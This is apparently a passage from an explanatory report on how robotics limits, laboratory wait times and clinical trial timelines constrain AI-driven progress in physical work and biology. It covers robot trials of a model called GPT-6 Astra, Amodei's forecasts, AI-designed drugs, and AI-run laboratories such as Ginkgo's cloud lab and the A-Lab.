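GPT-6 Astra recovers from many errors. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the Joint Research Team gave it ten times the usual number of steps, and its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%. But the extra steps didn't help when the model misjudged what had gone wrong. For example, it kept pulling the pieces of a jigsaw apart while trying to close the last gaps. They also didn't help when a mistake was irreversible. In one trial, a cup tipped over early on. The robot set it upright and went on pouring, but the liquid had already spilled all over the table.

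Factories can limit both problems by keeping the task short and the surroundings stable. At a Chinese plant that makes wheel bearings, about a dozen of Leju's Kuavo humanoids load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a cycle of 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and a success rate above 98%. At 98%, a robot would fail on average once every 50 cycles, or about every half hour. With 15 robots running at once, someone would have to deal with a failure about every two minutes, unless the robots could correct it themselves.

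Slowness is less of a problem, because a robot can work longer hours than a person. At 15 seconds a part, a worker loads 1,920 parts in an eight-hour shift, and a Kuavo taking 37.5 seconds a part would load the same number in 20 hours. So far, though, the robots have run for only about 1,000 hours in a year, less than three hours a day. They also needed about 15,000 rounds of grasp training before they could hold the parts steadily, and oily floors, changing light and passing people caused problems that had not arisen in the laboratory.

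Other factories report widely varying results. 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* reports that four AgiBot robots in a tablet factory carried out final quality checks for a full shift, taking 18 to 20 seconds per check and succeeding over 99.9% of the time. At the reported 310 units an hour, they failed no more than about once every three hours. Xiaomi's two humanoids, fitting nuts in its car plant, completed 90.2% of their work over three hours. They kept up with the line's 76-second cycle, but Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* quotes the company's president calling them "more like the interns". Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, another Chinese maker, told the Financial Times its Walker S2 does 30 to 50% as much work as a person.

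All these figures come from the companies that make or use the robots, and each covers one narrow job. They show that robots can be very reliable when someone has prepared the job for them. In Dyna Robotics' commercial laundry work, for example, 99% of more than 200,000 towels passed the quality check, but the towels were simple and uniform. A person can learn a similar job in a day or so, while JAKA needs 57 days to prepare its Kargo robot for a new job, according to UA.NEWS's *China's JAKA Unveils a Wheeled Humanoid and an Industrial Robot*.

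### Tests by outsiders

The GPT-6 Astra trials have the advantage that neither the Joint Research Team nor Galbot made the model, though Galbot is a robot company. The trials also help test the doubters' argument, because Astra is the kind of system that automates cognitive work. If it can also control robots, cognitive and physical work may be automated closer together in time than the doubters expect.

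The Joint Research Team ran Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without training it on any of them. People wrote notes for it about things like joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes about where to grasp. Each trial normally lasted up to an hour. An operator stood by with an emergency stop, and a person judged the outcome. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It succeeded in 9 of 23 trials of navigating and searching with a mobile robot, and in 2 of 4 trials of folding cloth with one arm. It failed all 11 trials with the plug, but with so few trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 24%.

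The model also depended on human help with unfamiliar hardware. With one pair of robot hands, it failed all three grasping attempts, then succeeded in all three after people wrote grasping routines for it.

In simulation, Galbot compared Astra with π0.5. On ten tasks from the RoboLab test, which offers no training examples, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and π0.5 in 18. Most of these tasks involved picking something up and putting it somewhere, and the Joint Research Team's success rate on RoboLab was only moderate. On ten harder RoboDojo tasks, which included folding clothes and building towers, Astra alone had a success rate of 26%. The rate rose to 48% when π0.5 proposed the movements and Astra corrected them. The combined system used π0.5's movements for 86% of its steps, so Astra rescued many attempts by correcting a small share of the decisions. Changing the grip on an object already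 in the hand remained difficult, and Astra did worse at it than networks trained only for that task.

Astra's biggest practical problem is how long the model takes to compute. Simulators pause during the computing, but the real world keeps moving. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while the computing took 55 minutes on average. The real humanoid stood waiting for about 90% of each run, and one manipulation trial lasted over an hour.

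The Joint Research Team built a simulated apartment where time keeps passing during computation. Astra controlled a robot there with no demonstrations. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds and the egg charred. It left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap that needed to be turned, and the sink overflowed. These are only a few episodes, but they show that much of a household job isn't stated in the instruction.

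### Bodies or control

If only software holds back today's robots, better software could improve all of them at once, but if their bodies are the limit, someone has to design and build new ones. Teleoperation can help distinguish the two, because if a person can do a task by controlling the robot remotely, its arms and hands must be adequate for that task.

Robot bodies are good enough for many ordinary tasks when a person controls them remotely, as each successful teleoperated demonstration in a training set shows. Some companies rely on this commercially. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can schedule remote human experts for harder chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The service makes sense only if a person can do more with the robot than its own software can. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning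 robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, likewise says that operators had to take over in many unusual cases.

The test has two weaknesses. Developers choose tasks they can demonstrate, so their training sets leave out whatever the hardware can't do. Also, an operator can often see the whole scene, while the robot has only its own cameras. One of the Joint Research Team's robots failed to put a flower in a vase because its wrist camera had no view of the opening. A two-armed robot succeeded after Astra moved the free arm to get a better view. A human operator standing beside the first robot might have succeeded, which would have made the robot's sensors seem better than they were.

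A fairer comparison would have operators and software attempt the same tasks with the same robot and camera images. Robot companies rarely publish such comparisons. Simulated trials come closer, because researchers change the controller while the body stays fixed. On RoboDojo, the Joint Research Team measured 7% success for π0.5 alone and 54% when Astra studied demonstrations beforehand and corrected π0.5. Astra reached 82% without π0.5 once it had the demonstrations and the extra steps. The simulated arms could therefore do at least four-fifths of the tasks that π0.5 mostly failed.

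Physical robots have hardware limits that simulated ones don't. A robot hand reached 62 °C during repeated grasps and had to stop. Both of a mobile robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. UBTech's humanoid needs a person to change its hands between jobs. Hardware also seems to be the more likely limit on moving objects within the hand, such as turning a small screw between the fingers, because a simple gripper can't make that movement however well someone controls it.

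Control seems to be the main limit on picking, sorting, tidying and folding, while hands, sensors and endurance matter more for fine or prolonged work. A long delay is less likely for those first four tasks, because control software can improve quickly and be installed on robots already in use.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast robots are improving in a way that can be compared with software tasks. Researchers can track the length of the programming jobs that AI completes because they can give successive models the same jobs, but robot developers keep changing the robot, the objects and the definition of success. JAKA says it has cut the time its robot takes to handle a container from 105 seconds to 28, with its engineers helping on site, but this is one task in prepared factories. Rivière and Denain's list could serve as a baseline if someone repeated it every year with the same pass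 marks.

Astra's results suggest that the pace of progress may depend less on robotics than it used to. A model not trained for particular robots beat π0.5 on simple tasks, and a faster successor could narrow the gap further without new hardware. The model would have to run roughly 40 to 400 times faster to keep up with the movements in RoboDojo. Alternatively, developers could train a small, fast network on its successful attempts, but then the robot would again have to cope with situations those attempts didn't cover.

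## What limits the speed of experimental biology

Better robots would speed up only part of laboratory biology, the doubters' other main example. A robot may fill a dish with cells faster than a technician can, but the cells won't grow any faster. This limit matters mainly when transformation is measured in years of scientific progress. In medicine, a discovery also has to become a treatment before it helps anyone.

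### The parts of a project

Suppose a team wants a new protein that sticks to a cancer cell. Choosing which cancer to target and designing the protein on a computer are cognitive tasks, but someone then has to make the protein. *Levers for Biological Progress*, a 2024 Asimov Press essay by Niko McCarty, describes how. A protein of 1,000 amino acids requires a DNA molecule of 3,000 letters, which costs hundreds of dollars from a synthesis company. Biologists put the DNA into living cells and extract the protein the cells make. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week.

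Biology experiments involve both handling and waiting, and the length of the wait depends on the organism. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Growing a thousand cells into a million takes ten rounds of division, or a little over three hours for *E. coli* and about ten days for human cells. Animal experiments can take months, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

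Adding workers or robots can't shorten the time an experiment spends waiting, because waiting is neither a cognitive nor a physical task, but a better method can sometimes avoid the wait. McCarty suggests that *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, could replace *E. coli* in some work. He also hopes for ways to copy DNA without any organism. Either change might take a day or two off an experiment.

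Next, the team measures and analyses the results. AI can do much of the analysis, but the measurements depend on instruments, and many measurements kill the cell, so biologists get a snapshot when they want to watch a process. Then the team runs another experiment, either to follow up on the result or because something went wrong. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, has described a project that kept failing until his laboratory found, after six months, that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. If the protein is meant as a medicine, trials in people come last and usually take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

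### A 100-day example

A hypothetical project with ten rounds of experiments shows how these parts interact. Each round takes three days of thought, three of handling and four of waiting. If n is the number of rounds, and t, h and w are the days of thought, handling and waiting in each, the project takes n × (t + h + w) days, or 10 × (3 + 3 + 4) = 100. Each row of the table includes the improvements from the rows above it.

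| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 + 3 + 4 | 100 |
| Thought becomes instant | 10 | 0 + 3 + 4 | 70 |
| Handling becomes three times as fast | 10 | 0 + 1 + 4 | 50 |
| The team needs half as many rounds | 5 | 0 + 1 + 4 | 25 |

Doubters point out that instant thought saves only 30 days if the team still runs every experiment, however intelligent the AI becomes. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments, by choosing ones that reveal more or by predicting results well enough to skip some. Each skipped experiment saves handling and waiting time as well as thinking time. The dispute is therefore about how many experiments better thinking would make unnecessary.

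To finish in 10 days, ten times sooner, the team could run only two rounds instead of ten, even if thinking took no time and handling were fast. Running experiments in parallel also reduces the number of rounds, but only when no experiment depends on another's result. The team can put ten variants of the protein into ten dishes on the same day, but it has to test the first version before it can make a second that corrects the first one's faults.

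### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known case that AI could greatly speed up biology. Amodei used to work in biology and now runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run.

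Amodei rejects the idea that such AI would transform the world in days. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and lists five factors that limit the benefit:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
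- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody could predict them much better than people do now.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects these factors to hold AI back a great deal at first. The physical laws are fixed, but he expects the other factors to matter less as AI finds ways around them. For example, it might develop a test in cells that replaces a test in animals.

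Dario Amodei bases his forecast for biology on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

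He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lengthy searching. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. And many began as small projects that few people thought promising, so money was not the main obstacle.

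Each of these observations has another possible explanation. The same people may keep succeeding partly because a first success brings them funds, equipment and the best students. Biologists spent some of the 25 years before CRISPR became a tool doing the experiments that showed what it does in bacteria, which nobody could have deduced. Successful ideas also look more obvious in hindsight because we forget the equally plausible ones that failed. Amodei's evidence makes it likely that more good researchers would speed biology up, but it doesn't establish that they would do so tenfold.

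He also gives reasons for stopping at ten. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if AI can run many projects at once but can't finish any one of them very quickly. In the invented project, n and w would each have a minimum, while the number of projects could keep growing.

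Running ten times as many research projects takes about ten times the labour, instruments and animals, unless each project needs fewer experiments. The millions of virtual biologists Amodei envisions could plan far more experiments than the world's laboratories could run. His forecast therefore relies on robots or human labour directed by AI more than his emphasis on intelligence suggests.

Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks are unavoidable, given that AI would put more intellectual work into them than civilisation has ever put into any subject. This is a fair reason to be uncertain about the minimum, but the commenter doesn't estimate how far n or w would fall.

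### Missing data

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes for biology and wrote his essay in reply to him. But he thinks poor data might keep even a superintelligent system from using its full abilities there. Biologists can't reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene, so they have to try it. Although *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions.

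Organisms also compensate for changes. For example, related proteins can take over some of a missing protein's functions. When researchers deleted the important gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest survived and seemed entirely normal. Someone who knew only what Akt1 does would have trouble predicting either outcome.

Many biologists want to build a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace experiments on real cells. Such a model would greatly reduce n. McCarty argues that nobody can build one by computation alone, because its makers first need measurements of how real cells change over time. Even with better AI, they would therefore have to run more experiments first.

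AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, shows how much work prediction can save and what it requires. According to an August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body in 2021, after researchers had spent about 50 years working out half as many by hand. A structural biologist said at the time that everything he had been working on seemed to be finished. But AlphaFold learned from a large, clean public collection of measured protein structures, and scientists already had ways to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Old laboratory records can't substitute for one, because researchers often left out important variables or wrote them in paper notebooks.

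So n falls furthest where people have already done many similar experiments. For new questions, researchers have to collect the data first, and they can't collect some kinds quickly. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer there is no practical way to measure the lifespans of large numbers of primates.

In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Reed Albergotti (2026) takes a different optimistic view, expecting breakthroughs to come from industrial-scale trial and error in automated laboratories that run day and night. This would increase the number of experiments rather than reduce it, and progress would depend on machines and materials at least as much as on intelligence. Costs would then matter a great deal. McCarty reports that the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020.

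Cheaper and better tools do not guarantee more medicines. The cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Yet the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over six decades. It attributes about three-quarters of the cost of developing a drug to candidates that fail. Amodei's tenfold increase in discoveries could therefore happen without a tenfold increase in treatments, because how many discoveries become treatments depends largely on trials in people.

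### Why trials take so long

Drug companies test a new medicine on people in three main stages. Phase I trials check safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test whether it works in a large group, usually by comparing it with a placebo or an existing drug.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei blames some of the delay in approving new drugs on bureaucracy, but he thinks much of it arises because most new drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once, is quite compatible with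 his forecast.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better drugs might shorten clinical trials to a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, replied in 2026 in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A team that is sure its drug works still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the results.

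Recent figures support her distinction. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), using data from the research firm IQVIA, reports that median development time, from the first trial to approval, was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Productivity improved in 2025 because more late-stage trials succeeded, but development took longer than in 2024.

Recruiting patients accounts for much of the time. In 2025, a typical trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). At that pace, enrolment for three trials would take four years. The IQVIA Institute also found that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Teslo expects AI to help choose hospitals and find suitable patients, but she doesn't expect large savings without changes to the rules.

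Teslo recommends, among other changes, adopting Australia's system, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. In the United States, researchers typically need clearance from both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trials begin about twice as fast in Australia. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the delay clearly depends on the law, so removing it would take government action rather than robots or greater intelligence.

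Follow-up is harder to shorten because a trial has to run long enough to measure its endpoint, the outcome that shows whether the drug works. If the endpoint is survival after five years, the trial takes at least five years. Researchers can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the later outcome, such as bone density in place of fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate. She says the main obstacles were data scattered among companies, little funding and an opaque approval process.

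Amodei and Teslo both want more surrogate endpoints and think AI could help find them. But AI needs data from human trials to establish that an early sign predicts the later outcome, and those trials run at today's pace. Teslo wants many more early trials, and sooner, because they would also supply the human data that AI needs to design better drugs.

The COVID vaccines are poor evidence that clinical trials in general could take only a year. Infections were so common that researchers could count enough cases to judge the vaccines within months, and tens of thousands of people volunteered for each of the main trials. Even a very effective Alzheimer's drug would have neither advantage.

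### Whether better drugs need smaller trials

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) repeats the argument that drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller, cheaper trials. The statistics support this. In a trial that counts events such as fractures, with two groups of equal size, the number of events needed is about 31 / (ln r)², where r is the risk on the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. This assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of a false alarm. A trial of a drug that cuts fractures by 30% (r = 0.7) needs about 250 fractures, while a trial of one that cuts them by 70% (r = 0.3) needs about 22.

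Suppose 2% of the comparison group break a bone each year. A trial of the weaker drug would need about 4,800 people for three years, and a trial of the stronger one about 1,700 people for one year. Better drugs could therefore shorten even the kind of trial Teslo considers hardest to shorten.

But a small, short trial can miss harm. If half of those 1,700 people took the drug, a side effect that struck one person in 1,000 each year would appear less than once on average, too rarely to tell from chance. The trial also couldn't show what happens after five years of treatment. And the calculation assumes that the drug is tested against a weak alternative. If doctors already have a good drug, a new one can offer only a modest improvement, so the trial has to be large again.

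Teslo uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, to show that trials with a high success rate can still be slow and expensive. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, rats with their ovaries removed, and 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Trial costs may not be the only reason there are so few, since cheap generic drugs already treat the disease and limit what a new one could earn.

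Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that private companies invested 112% more in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. If AI produces more good candidates while trials remain slow, companies will probably concentrate on diseases with quick endpoints rather than ageing, which has the slowest endpoints and is where Amodei hopes for some of the greatest benefits.

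Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials win approval, and each failure uses up money and patients. Intelligence could help a great deal by finding better candidates and so reducing the number of attempts for each success, as it could in the laboratory. But even a perfect drug would have to go through its own trials. On today's timelines, one that entered Phase I in 2027 would reach patients in about 2037.

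Amodei proposes cutting some trial steps. He thinks AI could soon predict whether a drug is toxic, choose the dose, and use existing patient records in place of part of the comparison group. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting such methods. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends stricter conditions, with developers testing these models against real patients' outcomes and regulators still requiring a randomised trial wherever nothing else can settle the question. If regulators followed these recommendations, AI would replace trial steps first for familiar kinds of drugs, where earlier patients have supplied the data, and last for the entirely new treatments that Amodei expects.

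### What AI-designed drugs have shown

According to Transformer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market as of August 2026. The label is used loosely. For example, developers used machine learning on Moderna's cancer vaccine, but its first trial began before ChatGPT was released, and Transformer considers it a stretch to say that AI discovered the vaccine.

The most cited figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which found that 80 to 90% of molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in Phase I. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase II, AI-discovered molecules succeeded about 40% of the time, much the same as other drugs. The sample was small, with 75 molecules having entered trials since 2015 and 67 still in trials in 2023.

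On these figures, AI has made molecules safer and easier for the body to handle, but no more likely to treat the disease. Even the Phase I result is open to dispute, because most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway, as Andreas Bender and colleagues note in work cited by the review.

Improving the Phase I success rate alone has a limited effect. If 52% of ordinary candidates pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II and 58% of those pass Phase III, about 12% pass all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 85% increases the total to about 20%. If AI also doubled the Phase II rate to 80%, the total would reach 39%. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on Phase II, where researchers find out whether they understood the disease.

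Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is among the most advanced drugs said to have been designed with AI. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it that way. Takeda (2026) reported that in two Phase III trials, about 70% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. In a third trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely more than 2.5 times as often as Sotyktu, a rival drug newer than apremilast.

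Sotyktu acts on the same protein as zasocitinib, TYK2, so biologists already knew that blocking TYK2 helps against psoriasis. The designers of zasocitinib found a better molecule for a known purpose. This is an advance, and it fits the Phase I and Phase II figures, but it doesn't show that AI can work out what causes a disease.

Zasocitinib also tests Amodei's claim that strong drugs need only small trials. With an effect that large, about 15 people in each group would usually have been enough to show that the pill beats a placebo. Takeda's application to the FDA nevertheless uses data from nearly 3,000 patients, some of them followed for more than a year. A tiny trial would have missed the difference in serious medical problems, which affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib during the first 16 weeks, compared with under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. Takeda says the trials revealed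 no new safety concerns. The FDA has given the application priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Insilico's drug rentosertib will be a more direct test of how useful AI is for understanding disease, because the company used AI to choose the drug's target as well as to design the molecule. After a 12-week trial in patients with a scarring lung disease, Insilico registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients in July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). In December 2025, Generate:Biomedicines began a Phase III trial of an antibody it had engineered with AI.

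There are early signs of a wider improvement. Alex Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, writes of a "tantalizing benefit" for drug programmes that use AI, and the institute's report found higher success rates for such programmes at smaller companies. These companies chose whether to use AI, so those that did may also have had more money or easier targets. AI may already be raising the share of drugs that succeed, but it has not yet visibly sped up development, which the same report found was as slow overall as at any time in the past decade.

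## What AI-run laboratories have achieved

In an AI-run laboratory, AI chooses the experiments and machines do most of the handling. The clearest successes so far are better recipes and molecules for purposes where researchers could already test candidates quickly.

### How the loop works

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, meaning an automated laboratory that customers control through software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the two companies connected it to GPT-5. Each round had five steps:

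1. GPT-5 received a goal, a list of available ingredients and the results so far. It then designed a plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells, by specifying what should go into each well.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out.
3. Other software turned the approved designs into machine instructions.
4. Robotic arms and a track moved the plates between instruments that dispensed liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured the product.
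5. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

Laboratories have used liquid-handling robots for decades, but people usually choose the experiments and interpret the results. A few earlier laboratories let a statistical program choose the next experiment. A language model can also read papers, propose ingredients that nobody had listed and give its reasons.

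People still do a lot of the work. In the paper on the Ginkgo project, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues credit eight people with preparing, loading and unloading materials and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' protocols and made the DNA and the cell extract.

Staff also handled the unexpected problems. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from supposedly identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several of the stock solutions, tested them by hand and brought the typical variation down to 17%. They also bought the new ingredients GPT-5 requested when those were for sale, but most of the enzymes weren't, so the project went ahead without them.

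### What fell by 40%

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate, the contents of broken-open cells. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that made one test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount in a well from the brightness.

In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates holding 29,527 different mixtures. The more widely quoted figure of 36,000 covers all the project's mixtures, on about 580 plates. Every mixture was a variation on one recipe, so the project was much narrower than "36,000 experiments" suggests.

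The ingredients for a gram of the protein cost $422 with the best new recipe, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, which Olsen and colleagues had reported in 2025. A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less than a litre of Olsen's and produced 27% more protein (3.04 grams against 2.39), which together account for the 40% reduction. The costs exclude machines, staff and computing.

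Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe. But GPT-5 didn't set either amount, because the robots added fixed amounts that were smaller than Olsen's. It could reduce the cost only by changing the other ingredients and raising the yield.

How much GPT-5 contributed to the higher yield is also unclear. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data-analysis tools and Olsen's paper, but Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the lysate and the DNA. Smith and colleagues report no run in which people or a conventional optimisation program designed mixtures for the same robots, which would have shown how much GPT-5 added. They also took the baseline from Olsen's published figures instead of testing Olsen's recipe with Ginkgo's lysate, so better lysate could explain part of the gain.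 Smith and colleagues are all current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo. Still, the six best recipes cut the cost by 33 to 40%, so the result doesn't depend on a single measurement.

The $422 figure comes from tests that people did by hand in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in the robots' plates. On the plates, the same recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the roughly 0.25 from Olsen's recipe. A different recipe reached 0.72 on the plates, although its results varied widely. The robots' results therefore only partly predicted performance in tubes, and people had to check the best recipes.

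The project also shows that such laboratories run far more slowly than biology allows. Each reaction usually took 20 hours, so six rounds could have finished within a week if nothing else had caused delay. The first three rounds took four months and the last three took two. Most of that time must have gone on things like preparing materials, queuing for machines and fixing problems, all of which engineers can speed up.

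Other proteins were harder to make. When the researchers tried one of the new recipes on 12 of them, a standard test clearly showed six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### The 79-fold gain in cloning

Cloning, in molecular biology, means joining a gene to a carrier piece of DNA and getting bacteria to copy it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning protocol, and scientists carried them out and gave it the results. The study scored each version of the protocol by the number of correct clones, confirmed by sequencing, that it produced from a fixed amount of DNA.

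The best protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard one. When tested separately, GPT-5's change to how the DNA is joined gave a 2.6-fold gain, and its change to how the DNA is put into bacteria gave a 36-fold gain. GPT-5 developed the joining change over five rounds, learning from each, but suggested the other in a single batch of 13 ideas, without feedback. The loop of experiment and revision, which is the point of an AI-run laboratory, therefore produced the smaller gain. The joining change was more original, though, because it used two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before.

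Many early gains shrank on retesting. Scientists had measured each of the 44 joining protocols only once, and because the measurements were noisy, some of the best results were due to luck. The winning protocol still performed well when they repeated it three times.

A 79-fold gain in cloning matters most to teams building collections of thousands or millions of gene variants, and it doesn't make research 79 times faster. A biologist who needs one correct clone can usually get it from the standard protocol. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes, because the standard method is simpler and more robust.

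Red Queen Bio and a partner, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that turns a protocol in plain English into movements. People got 2.39 times as many bacterial colonies with one of GPT-5's early protocols as with the standard protocol, and the robot got 2.13 times as many. But the robot's colony counts were about a tenth of the people's with either protocol. Its results are good enough for finding better protocols, though the low counts would be a serious drawback when the cells or DNA are scarce.

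### Molecules that AI designs and laboratories test

The amount of laboratory work also depends on how often the AI's proposals are right. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that two Claude models had designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked. If each design has a 20% chance of working, testing 14 gives about a 96% chance that at least one will work.

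Success rates varied widely around the average, from 90% for some targets to zero for others. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), the models succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. Most of the targets are standard and well studied, and only two were new to such tests. Binding to a target is also only the first thing a medicine has to do.

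Anthropic published more drug-design projects in October. Inc. Russia (2026) describes one with BigHat Biosciences, which has an automated laboratory. Claude proposed changes to two antibody fragments, and the laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. Several bound their target more than ten times as strongly as the originals. The project applied a complete AI-run loop to possible medicines, but it handled about 100 variants a week, compared with about 1,400 mixtures a week at Ginkgo. One likely reason is that BigHat had to make every variant before testing it, while Ginkgo's robots combined ingredients that were already prepared.

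In a project with Divergence Labs, which works on food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. The company wants one molecule that binds IgE, the antibody that sets off allergic reactions, and removes it from immune cells. The first tests found three designs that bind IgE and 20 that remove it from the cells. Three of those 20 removed it better than a standard drug. The company still has to combine binding and removal in one molecule. These results come from Anthropic and its partners, and nobody has tested the molecules in people.

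### Making something and discovering something

Success is fairly easy to define when an automated laboratory is trying to improve a known recipe. A claim to have discovered something new also depends on interpreting the result correctly, which the laboratory can get wrong even if its machines work perfectly.

The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic materials. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in Nature that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged.

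Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded in PRX Energy in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had assumed that each element would occupy its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions at random. The automated analysis wasn't reliable enough to tell the two arrangements apart. Ceder accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The A-Lab showed that robots could make inorganic samples day and night, but not that the samples were new.

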